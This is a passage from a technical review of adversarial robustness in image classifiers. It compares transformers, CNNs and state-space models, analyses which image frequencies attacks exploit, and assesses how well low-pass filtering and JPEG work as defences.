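The 8.3-point gain in clean accuracy is probably too large to come from convolution alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pretraining both designs for the same number of passes on JFT-300M, Google's in-house dataset of 303 million images. ViT-B/16 reached 84.15% on ImageNet, and the version with a ResNet-50 front end reached 85.58%, a gain of 1.4 points. The advantage disappeared for larger transformers.

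Image size may have differed too. The public checkpoint of this hybrid takes 384 × 384 pixel images and has 99.0 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_r50_s16_384.orig_in21k_ft_in1k*. Shao and colleagues list their hybrid with 87 million parameters, the same as ViT-B/16, and it's unclear whether they used this checkpoint or ran the model with images of that size.

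Their own results show how much training matters. Several of their models have essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16, with no added convolution:

| Model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Pretraining on 14 million images | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet only, strong augmentation | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| Distilled DeiT-B | As DeiT-B, with a CNN as teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% |
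| ViT-SAM-B/16 | ImageNet only, sharpness-aware | 76.7% | 59.8% |

Augmentation means altering the training images, for example by distorting or mixing them. DeiT-B is more accurate than ViT-B/16 but much less robust. Its robust accuracy is lower than even the ResNet hybrid's. A change in training can therefore produce the trade-off that Shao and colleagues attribute to convolution, with a larger loss of robustness.

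Training can also avoid the trade-off. In distillation, a network learns from a teacher's predictions as well as from the labels. Distillation doubled DeiT-B's robust accuracy and slightly raised its clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. A model trained this way beat ViT-B/16 by 1 point on clean images and by 20 points under AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 0.003, its accuracy was still 26.0%, compared with 5.4% for ViT-B/16. It also had no extra pretraining data, so the sharpness-aware method was not the only difference between the two models.

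Clean accuracy does not reliably predict robust accuracy. Distilled DeiT-B and Swin-S both score 81.8% on clean images, but 42.7% and 7.9% respectively under AutoAttack. Swin's local windows may be part of the reason, since all four sizes of Swin that Shao and colleagues tested scored below 8% under AutoAttack.

Isolating the effect of convolution would require training the same transformer with and without the convolutional front end, on the same data and at the same resolution, and then running AutoAttack on both versions. The comparison of public checkpoints includes nothing close to such a controlled test.

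### A CNN and a transformer of equal size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that an early version of this work compared transformers with much smaller CNNs, and that the models had different training data, schedules and augmentation. They trained a DeiT-S with 22 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with 25 million, each for 100 passes through ImageNet, and got almost equal clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%).

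DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8% under AutoAttack at 0.001. The attack covered all 50,000 validation images, so the 4.3-point difference is not a sampling error, but it is far smaller than the 35-point difference between the public ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d models. Both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 scored 0% at 4/255.

Even this comparison was not fully matched, because DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and strong augmentation, including mixup, while ResNet-50 was trained with stochastic gradient descent and no such augmentation. Ma and colleagues found that CNNs trained with stochastic gradient descent were usually more robust than those trained with Adam, so the difference in optimisers may have reduced the transformer's measured advantage. The difference in augmentation may have shifted the result in either direction.

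Bai, Mei and colleagues then used adversarial training at 4/255, with a single attack step per update to save computation. With the usual strong augmentation, DeiT-S failed to learn and had about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. The table shows the final networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

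| Network | Activation function | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU in the ResNet with GELU, the activation function that transformers normally use, removed the 9-point gap. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, whereas the slope of GELU(x) = x · Φ(x) changes smoothly. Bai, Mei and colleagues attribute the gain to this smoothness, following earlier work that found ReLU's abrupt slope change weakens adversarial training. The ResNet kept all its convolutions, so convolution can't have caused the gap.

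However, GELU does not explain the results for public models with standard training, because ConvNeXt-S uses it and scored 15.9% under AutoAttack at 0.001, about the same as the older CNNs.

Training the ResNet and DeiT-S in exactly the same way proved impractical. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. DeiT-S learned with the CNN recipe, but its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%, and its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. Shao and colleagues said they used each designer's own checkpoint because a recipe that suits one architecture can handicap the other.

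The transformer's lead also disappeared after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a transformer with 4-pixel patches scored 47.6% under AutoAttack and a large CNN, WideResNet-34-10, scored 48.4%. The transformer had higher clean accuracy (85.9% against 80.3%), but it had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining. Convolution may even help in this setting. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a convolutional stem made both ViT and ConvNeXt more robust.

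Recent reviews largely agree with the critics. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that early claims of transformer robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the comparisons as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

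### Training a transformer to use high frequencies

If using high frequencies were enough to make a transformer fragile, then training a plain transformer to use them more, without changing its architecture, should also make it fragile. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tried to raise clean accuracy with this kind of training.

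They first tested networks on filtered ImageNet images. A ViT-B (82.0% clean accuracy) did better than a ResNet-50 (79.8%) on images with only low frequencies, but worse on images with only high frequencies. Swin-B and two other transformers with local or multi-scale processing matched ViT-B on low frequencies and beat it on high ones. This fits the explanation of Shao and colleagues, who found the Swin models to be among the least robust they tested.

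When Bai, Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B with a CNN as teacher, clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, and most of the improvement came from better use of high frequencies. Among the public models, those distilled from a CNN had much higher robust accuracy. These results come from different training runs, so they only indirectly suggest that a transformer can use more high-frequency detail and still become more robust.

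Gains in accuracy can also come from coarser features. Without strong augmentation, ViT-B reached 76.7% accuracy. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy by 4.1 points and helped most on low frequencies. RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it by 2.1 points and helped most on high frequencies.

The method that Bai, Yuan and colleagues propose, HAT, trains on clean and attacked images together. For each image it minimises

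L(x, y) + max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ 3 · L(x + δ, y) + 0.01 · D(x + δ, x) ],

where D measures how much the network's predictions for the attacked and clean images differ. The budget is 2/255, with three PGD steps. Ordinary adversarial training leaves out the first term and continues to the end, whereas HAT uses attacked images for the first 200 passes through the data and only ordinary images for the last 100.

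Restricting the perturbations to one frequency band at a time tested whether frequency mattered. Low-frequency perturbations left clean accuracy at 81.9%, high-frequency ones raised it to 83.0%, and unrestricted ones raised it to 83.2%. The network trained on high-frequency perturbations was also better at classifying images from their high frequencies alone. Longer ordinary training with the same amount of computation reached only 82.4%.

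HAT also improved models other than plain transformers, raising clean accuracy by 0.5 points for Swin-B and 0.4 points for a ResNet-50. It was most useful when data were scarce, adding 7.1 points for a ViT-B trained on an eighth of ImageNet.

HAT also made ViT-B less sensitive to random noise. When Bai, Yuan and colleagues repeated the single-wave test of Yin and colleagues, the network made fewer errors than the baseline, especially at high frequencies. Its error score on images with common corruptions such as blur and bad weather fell from 46.4 to 42.2. The network therefore relied more on high frequencies while becoming less sensitive to noise at those frequencies. One possible reason is that the attacked images reduced the weight the network put on uninformative fine detail, so it could use the rest better.

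The experiment by Bai, Yuan and colleagues shows that a network can make better use of high frequencies without becoming more sensitive to noise. They did not report accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, so it does not show whether the same is true of adversarial attacks. The last 100 passes on ordinary images may well have undone much of any adversarial robustness the network had gained.

### State-space models

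State-space models offer another way to combine distant parts of an image, without attention. They read the patches as a sequence and update a running summary h at each step:

hₜ = A · hₜ₋₁ + B · xₜ, yₜ = C · hₜ,

where xₜ is the current patch and yₜ the output. With fixed matrices A, B and C, this is the same as a convolution whose kernel is as long as the sequence and has the weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. VMamba, a state-space model for images, scans the patches in four directions and lets some of the matrices depend on the input. MambaVision is a hybrid of this design and a transformer.

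*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared visual state space models with ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, ViT-B kept 24.2% accuracy, while VMamba-B kept 51.2% and ConvNeXt-B kept 51.3%. Shao and colleagues found the opposite order between plain transformers and ConvNeXt at small perturbation budgets. However, a one-step attack is weak evidence, and 20 steps of PGD reduced every model's accuracy to nearly zero.

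*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found VMamba more robust than transformers, though making the model larger only weakly improved its robustness. Malik and colleagues similarly found that, under the one-step attack, the tiny and small state-space models beat Swin models of the same size, but the base-sized ones did not.

Malik and colleagues also ran PGD attacks on separate frequency ranges. Low-frequency attacks did little harm to the state-space models, ConvNeXt and Swin. High-frequency attacks quickly reduced the accuracy of every model, and ViT resisted them best, as Shao and colleagues would predict. But the state-space models were more robust than ViT to small-budget attacks across all frequencies, because an attacker can then use whichever frequencies work best.

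## Which frequencies attacks exploit, by dataset and architecture

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial attacks are a high-frequency problem, a low-frequency problem or neither. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure the frequencies involved. Four measurements are common, and they can give different results for the same network.

### Random noise at one frequency

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network makes mistakes when its images contain one extra wave. Yin and colleagues define the noisy image as

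x + r · v · U,

where U is a wave with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v sets the size of the noise, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They repeat the test for every frequency and direction and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequency in the centre.

Testing one wave at a time has some basis in theory. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) showed in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a single wave is the most disruptive input change for a linear convolutional network without downsampling. This follows from the convolution theorem, since one wave has the largest total amplification.

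A heat map compares frequencies fairly because every wave has the same size, but random noise is much weaker than an attack. Yin and colleagues used an ℓ2 size of 4 on CIFAR-10, eight times the standard budget. An attacker can also combine waves. If a linear classifier gives equal weight to 100 waves, the best combination shifts its score ten times as far as any single wave of the same ℓ2 size. A network can therefore have low error at every point of the heat map and still be easy to attack.

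### The spectrum of an ordinary attack

The second measurement is the average Fourier transform of finished PGD perturbations. For CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, Yin et al. and *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* both found that the energy was spread almost evenly over all waves. Only about a fifth of the waves in a 32 × 32 image have eight cycles or fewer, so most of the energy was at high frequencies.

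This spectrum shows how the energy of the PGD perturbation is distributed across frequencies, but not which part of the perturbation changed the label. It also depends on the attack algorithm. The spectrum of the loss gradient depends less on the algorithm. Krishnamachari and colleagues report it as the share of the gradient's power at each frequency, so two networks can have identical shares even if one is far more sensitive than the other at every frequency.

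### Filtering attacked images

In the third measurement, researchers attack an image, remove everything above a cutoff frequency and classify what is left. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* filters and classifies both clean and attacked images this way while gradually raising the cutoff. The accuracy gap between the two at each cutoff is the damage from the part of the perturbation below it.

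Blurring also removes evidence the network needs. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a standard ResNet-18 on blurred but otherwise unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It classified 17.9% correctly when only the 8 × 8 lowest frequencies were kept, and 46.7% with the 16 × 16 lowest. An attack on the 8 × 8 lowest frequencies therefore can't reduce accuracy on the blurrier images by more than 17.9 points, however harmful it would be in a sharp image.

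Filtering only the perturbation, as Shao and colleagues do in their filtered attack, avoids this. Swapping frequency bands between the clean and attacked copies of an image avoids it too, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* also does this for ResNet-18.

### Band-limited attacks

Searching within one band from the start measures vulnerability there most directly. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, take the gradient of the loss, ∇L, and keep only the chosen frequencies:

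g = D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇L) ).

D is the discrete cosine transform, and the mask M is 1 for frequencies in the band and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element. With a step size of α, the attacker then changes the image by

α · sign(g) under an ℓ∞ budget, or α · g/‖g‖ under an ℓ2 budget.

The ℓ2 step stays inside the band, but the sign operation in the ℓ∞ step leaks energy into other bands. Suppose g is a wave with one cycle across 32 pixels. Its signs form a square wave, +1 for 16 pixels and −1 for the next 16. The square wave has 81% of its energy in the one-cycle wave, 9% in the three-cycle wave, and the rest in faster waves of up to 15 cycles. Maiya and colleagues accept this leakage because they want their method to work with AutoAttack.

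Filtering out the leaked energy also raises the perturbation's peak. The one-cycle part of this square wave peaks at about 1.27 times the square wave's height, so it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget unless the attacker scales it down.

Band-limited attacks are also a check on unrestricted ones. With the same budget and full access to the network, the best band-limited attack can't beat the best unrestricted attack, because the unrestricted attacker could choose the same perturbation. If a band-limited attack does better in an experiment, the unrestricted search stopped too early.

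### The first low-frequency attacks

The first low-frequency attacks were meant to reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. An attacker who can see only a network's outputs has to query it with many random changes to an image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found that random low-frequency noise fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 more often than ordinary pixel noise of the same size. Restricting one query-based attack to low frequencies cut the median number of queries to about 1,000, a quarter of the original.

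They also restricted an attack that had full access to the network and looked for the smallest successful change:

| Share of the frequency range kept in each direction | Adjustable values | Mean squared change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

The attack still always succeeded when it used only 1/64 of the waves and no high frequencies, but the perturbation's ℓ2 size had to be about 1.6 times as large.

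Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether attacks benefit from low frequencies specifically or from any smaller search space. They compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of frequency components in each. Their targets included the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition, all built around adversarially trained networks, and they limited perturbations to 16/255 in most tests. The low-frequency attack always beat the other three.

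The low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted attack only when the target was a defended network, and it did worse against a network with standard training. When the attacker had full access and took ten steps towards any wrong label, the low-frequency attack was no better even against the adversarially trained network. It did better when the attacker could take only one step, so part of its benefit was a faster search.

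The advantage was larger and more consistent when the attacker computed the perturbation without the defence's preprocessing step. The perturbation was then optimised for a different system from the one it attacked, so the check on unrestricted attacks doesn't apply. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

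The same restriction only weakened attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 waves to 37.0% with the 8 × 8 lowest-frequency waves and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. The network already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images.

Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency changes at 16/255, which suggests that perturbations within the same ℓ∞ budget are not all equally hidden. Maiya and colleagues, who mostly used a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, describe low-frequency changes on larger datasets as imperceptible. The difference in budget may explain the disagreement.

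### CIFAR-10 compared with ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues compared datasets using one architecture, ResNet-18. They numbered the frequencies from 0 (lowest) to 63, attacked each separately, and measured the average spectrum of the gradient with respect to the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of networks with standard training were strongest at high frequencies, and attacks at those frequencies were more successful. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the gradients were already concentrated in the low to middle frequencies.

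This result could reflect image size. A pattern with ten cycles across the picture is in the upper half of the frequency range for a CIFAR-10 image, which can hold 16 cycles. In a 224 × 224 image, which can hold 112, the same pattern is in the lowest tenth. Maiya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, and found similar behaviour. The result also held for VGG-16, an older CNN, and for ℓ2 attacks.

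Huang and colleagues filtered PGD perturbations so that the low- and high-frequency parts contained the same number of waves. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Since CIFAR-100 images are as small as those in CIFAR-10, the classes or their number may matter as well as image size.

ImageNet networks can also be vulnerable outside the low to middle frequencies where attacks concentrate. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that those with standard training were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. The ImageNet heat map of Yin and colleagues also shows high sensitivity at all but the lowest frequencies, although it covers only waves of up to 31 cycles in each direction.

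Maiya and colleagues also measured how much the networks relied on each part of the spectrum during training. They split the spectrum into four bands and trained each network on images missing a set share of one band's frequencies, chosen at random. They used nine different shares, which made 36 networks per dataset, and tested them all on ordinary images. Removing 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest band barely changed accuracy on TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

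CIFAR-10 networks still need low frequencies, despite the small loss. When Wang and colleagues removed them completely from the training images, their networks did little better than guessing on ordinary images at most cutoffs. Maiya and colleagues' networks probably learned to handle low frequencies from the remaining tenth.

The experiment measures which frequencies networks need for training rather than which ones an attacker can exploit. Still, the order of the datasets matches the gradient results, since networks had more trouble learning without low frequencies on the datasets where their gradients were concentrated in the lower part of the spectrum.

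### The same constraint on three datasets

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints*, published in the same year, reached a similar conclusion by changing how networks train. It added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²,

where f gives the network's raw class scores, x_low is a low-pass copy of the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network to give the blurred and original images the same scores. A second version added a matching term for a high-pass copy.

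The table shows the best robust accuracy across several cutoffs, under PGD with a budget of 0.03. Small ImageNet has 224 × 224 images in ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Low-pass penalty | Low-pass and high-pass penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The low-pass penalty worked only on SVHN, where the label information is mostly at low frequencies and ordinary networks are already insensitive to high-frequency noise. Even on SVHN, the result depended on the cutoff, and a milder filter gave 0%. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, useful information is spread across the spectrum, and only the combined penalty helped. These figures come from PGD attacks, not AutoAttack.

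The same study concludes that attacks on high frequencies alone are inefficient, which seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Maiya and colleagues. Maiya and colleagues optimised their perturbations directly against the target network, whereas this study created them by attacking networks trained on high-pass images and then transferred them to an ordinary network. The transferred perturbations worked less often as the high-pass filter became stricter. A perturbation may fail to transfer because the two networks learned different high-frequency features, even if the ordinary network has high-frequency weaknesses of its own.

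The frequencies that attacks exploit depend on the network as well as the dataset. When Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on low-pass CIFAR-10 images, PGD perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and still reduced its accuracy to 0.05%.

### Attacks on phase

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) suspected that ordinary attacks are biased against CNNs because these attacks mostly change high frequencies. They compared an attack that changes pixel values with two others, one that changes the strengths of the waves that make up an image and one that changes their phases. Changing a wave's phase moves its peaks and troughs sideways.

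They measured the size of each change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared change),

in decibels (dB), with pixel values from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Changing every value by 4/255 gives 36 dB, and changing every value by 0.001 gives 60 dB.

The pixel attack was the most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the most effective against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When the changes were large enough for attacks to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the phase and strength attacks. Above about 45 to 50 dB, where all the attacks succeeded less often, the ResNets were the most vulnerable to the pixel attack, and ViT and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to the phase and strength attacks.

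Shao and colleagues used pixel attacks with budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 (roughly 60 to 40 dB). Their finding that plain transformers are more robust than CNNs comes mostly from the range and type of attack where Kim and colleagues also find an advantage for transformers.

A phase attack inherently favours low frequencies. Shifting a wave's phase by an angle θ changes the wave by 2 sin(θ/2) times its amplitude, so the same shift changes a weak high-frequency wave less than a strong low-frequency one. Yet when Kim and colleagues attacked the phases of images, the changes were concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly at low frequencies for the transformers, so the attack alone doesn't explain the difference between the networks.

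Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to the two lowest of ten frequency regions or to the highest. Against ViT-B, the high-frequency attack was the least effective and the unrestricted attack the most. Against ResNet-50, the high-frequency attack was more effective than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted search therefore missed better solutions, so the results for ResNet-50 may understate its vulnerability to phase attacks.

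Another test combined the Fourier amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B chose the label of the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 2.0%. Each network chose the label of the photograph that supplied the amplitudes in less than 0.3% of cases. ViT-B therefore relies more on phase than ResNet-50 does, but this test involved no attack and did not separate low frequencies from high ones.

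Frequency may not be the only reason phase attacks succeed. Kim and colleagues gradually changed images from their original to their attacked versions and tracked the features inside ViT-B and Swin-B. The features changed direction sharply along the way under the pixel attack, but moved in an almost constant direction under the phase attack. Kim and colleagues suggest that this steadier movement makes it easier for a phase attack to push the features towards a wrong class.

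The main transformers were also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, while the ResNets were trained only on the usual 1,000-class version, although Kim and colleagues report similar trends with equal data. DeiT-S, which was trained with a CNN teacher, was unusually vulnerable to the pixel attack. A version trained without the teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. The frequencies an attacker can exploit therefore depend on training as well as on attention.

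### Do transformers resist high-frequency attacks?

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* reports a similar difference between CNNs and transformers. It tested four CNNs and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) on CIFAR-10, mainly with PGD at 8/255. When the filter kept only low frequencies, the CNNs were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images. As the filter let more frequencies through, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies, and this gap grew quickly at middle frequencies. The study found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with other attacks, including AutoAttack.

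But part of this difference may come from how well the networks classify blurred images. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that transformers classify low-pass filtered ImageNet images better than CNNs do. If the same is true on CIFAR-10, transformers have more accuracy to lose at low frequencies.

The filter also keeps the low frequencies whenever it passes higher ones. If the low and middle parts of a perturbation have already fooled a transformer, adding the high part can have little further effect. The test therefore can't show whether the high part would have worked alone.

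This limit may also explain an apparent conflict over TinyImageNet. Huang and colleagues added filtered perturbations to sharp images and found that the low-frequency part was the most harmful to a ResNet-18, while *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* emphasises middle and high frequencies for CNNs. When Huang and colleagues blurred clean TinyImageNet images, keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of 64 × 64 frequencies, their standard ResNet-18 was only 3.0% accurate. On images this blurred, even a very harmful perturbation would produce almost no gap.

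These results support a limited version of the claim that transformers resist high-frequency perturbations. Plain transformers usually lose less accuracy than CNNs to high-frequency changes of the same size, but they aren't immune. The high-frequency part of the filtered attack by Shao and colleagues still greatly reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy.

The evidence that transformers are more vulnerable than CNNs to low-frequency perturbations is weaker. In the same filtered attack, the low-frequency part reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d by almost the same amount. Kim and colleagues found a clearer difference, but they used phase attacks, and the difference appeared mainly with larger perturbations.

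### A vision-language model

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran band-limited attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images and processes each image as a grid of patches. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench, projecting the perturbation back into the chosen frequency band after every signed step.

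The attack succeeded on 79.0% of the samples when limited to low frequencies, 82.3% when limited to high frequencies and 81.3% without a frequency limit. With 400 samples, each figure has a sampling error of about plus or minus four points, so the differences could be due to chance. Even if the patch-based design gives the model some resistance to high-frequency changes, it did not stop most high-frequency attacks at this budget.

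Wani and colleagues also found that random noise changed the model's answers about equally often in either band, and that removing either low or high frequencies could change an answer. They conclude that the model depends on both bands together. But at this budget, an attacker may succeed in almost any band against a network without adversarial training. Testing whether this model is weaker in one band would require attacks with much smaller budgets.

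## Suppressing high frequencies as a defence

If networks are vulnerable because they use high frequencies, removing those frequencies should make them robust. Researchers have tried filtering the input, smoothing the network's first layer, penalising its response to fine detail and altering the training images. These methods usually need far less computation than adversarial training. They also test whether using high frequencies causes the vulnerability, because they change the frequencies a network uses without training it on adversarial examples.

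### Filtering the input

In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) filtered images before passing them to two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, which they did not retrain. The filters included a low-pass filter, JPEG compression, soft-thresholding and principal component analysis (PCA). JPEG takes the cosine transform of each 8 × 8 pixel block, divides the strength of each wave by a constant and rounds the result, which sets many of the high-frequency waves to zero. Soft-thresholding splits the image into short, localised waves called wavelets and shrinks them all by a fixed amount, so the faintest disappear. PCA keeps only the patterns that account for most of the variation within the image.

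The table shows clean accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Filter | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA | 79.6% | 85.3% |

The low-pass filter lowered Inception-v3's accuracy by 10 points. Soft-thresholding, which selects patterns by strength instead of frequency, lowered it by 4.5 points. Part of each loss occurs because the network was trained on sharp images but tested on filtered ones.

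Of the filters Shaham and colleagues tested, JPEG generally did best against an attacker who had full access to Inception-v3 but didn't know about the filter. The results overstate how well all the filters work, because Shaham and colleagues chose the settings that performed best in this same test. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) also found that compression helps against two simple attacks, and attributed most of the gain to the loss of high frequencies.

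### Attacking through the filter

An attacker who knows about a low-pass filter can avoid the frequencies it removes. If F is the filter, the network receives

F(x + δ) = Fx + Fδ.

When δ contains only waves that the filter keeps, Fδ equals δ and the whole perturbation gets through. The chain rule gives the attacker the right direction:

gradient with respect to x = Fᵀg,

where g is the gradient with respect to the filtered image. If the filter keeps some waves unchanged and deletes the rest, Fᵀ equals F, so the attacker's gradient is g without the deleted waves. Shaham and colleagues derive this rule for any set of orthogonal patterns, including wavelets and principal components. The result is a band-limited attack on whatever band the filter leaves open.

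How much a filter helps depends on how much of the loss gradient is in the band it removes. If the gradient over a row of four pixels is g = (3, 1, 3, 1), a filter that keeps only the average changes the attacker's gradient to (2, 2, 2, 2). An attack with a small ℓ2 budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the norm of the gradient, so the filter reduces the increase from about 4.47ε to about 4ε.

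On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues keeps 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 waves, or 22%. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly over all waves, the filter reduces its norm to √0.22 ≈ 0.47 of its original value, so the attacker needs about twice the budget for the same damage. But a standard network already fails on nearly every image at 4/255, so with the filter it would still fail on nearly every image at 8/255. This rough estimate is consistent with the results for Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's network with blurred inputs, which gained robustness only at smaller budgets.

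Blurring also makes high frequencies fainter without removing them, so a classifier can learn to amplify them again. In the earlier worked example, the most accurate classifier gave a faint high-frequency feature 14.4 times the weight of a strong low-frequency one, and its robust accuracy was 31.7%. If a blur that makes the faint feature ten times fainter is added after training, the feature's effective weight falls to 1.44, clean accuracy falls from 99.5% to 97.1%, and robust accuracy rises to 90.5%. But if the classifier then trains on blurred images until it reaches the most accurate weights, it amplifies the feature ten times as much as before, and robust accuracy returns to 31.7%. Training can't undo the blur only if the blur removes the feature completely. Real networks may not fully recover the feature, though, because gradient descent learns very faint features slowly.

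JPEG is harder to attack in this way because it uses rounding, a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) avoids this problem with an approximation. The attacker compresses the image as the defence would, computes the gradient at the compressed image, and applies it to the original as if compression had changed nothing. This works because the two images are nearly the same.

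*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five defences: cropping and rescaling, reducing pixel values to 3 bits, JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100, rebuilding the image in a smoother form, and rebuilding it from patches. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy under the paper's attacks. Later attacks adapted to that defence reduced its accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget the paper had considered. Adapted attacks could also bypass each of the other four defences.

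Shaham and colleagues still rated JPEG highly after trying the same approximation. This may be because their much heavier compression, at quality 23, made the approximation less accurate, or because their search was weaker. Yin and colleagues argue that a defence that only removes high frequencies should not be expected to survive a worst-case attack. Their standard network made many errors even under random noise at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who searches the frequencies the defence leaves in place should find errors easily.

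### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Filters are more useful against accidental image corruption than against attackers, who can adapt to them. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a low-pass or high-pass filter on the input and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 common corruptions at five levels of severity.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
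| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 67.5% |

The low-pass filter made the network more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Noise has far more high-frequency energy than a photograph, and blur mainly alters high frequencies, so a network that never uses them loses little. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, which are the only ones the filtered network can use.

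The pattern was similar on ImageNet. With the low-pass filter, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.0% on images with Gaussian noise but fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on images with fog. A high-pass filter that removed only the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog to 64.6% and lowering it on noise to 39.8%.

Even for image corruptions, frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise whose average spectrum matched that of fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image distortions used in training, protected against corruptions better than filtering did. It averaged 86.1% on the corrupted images and slightly raised clean accuracy, to 96.9%.

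### Smoothing the first layer

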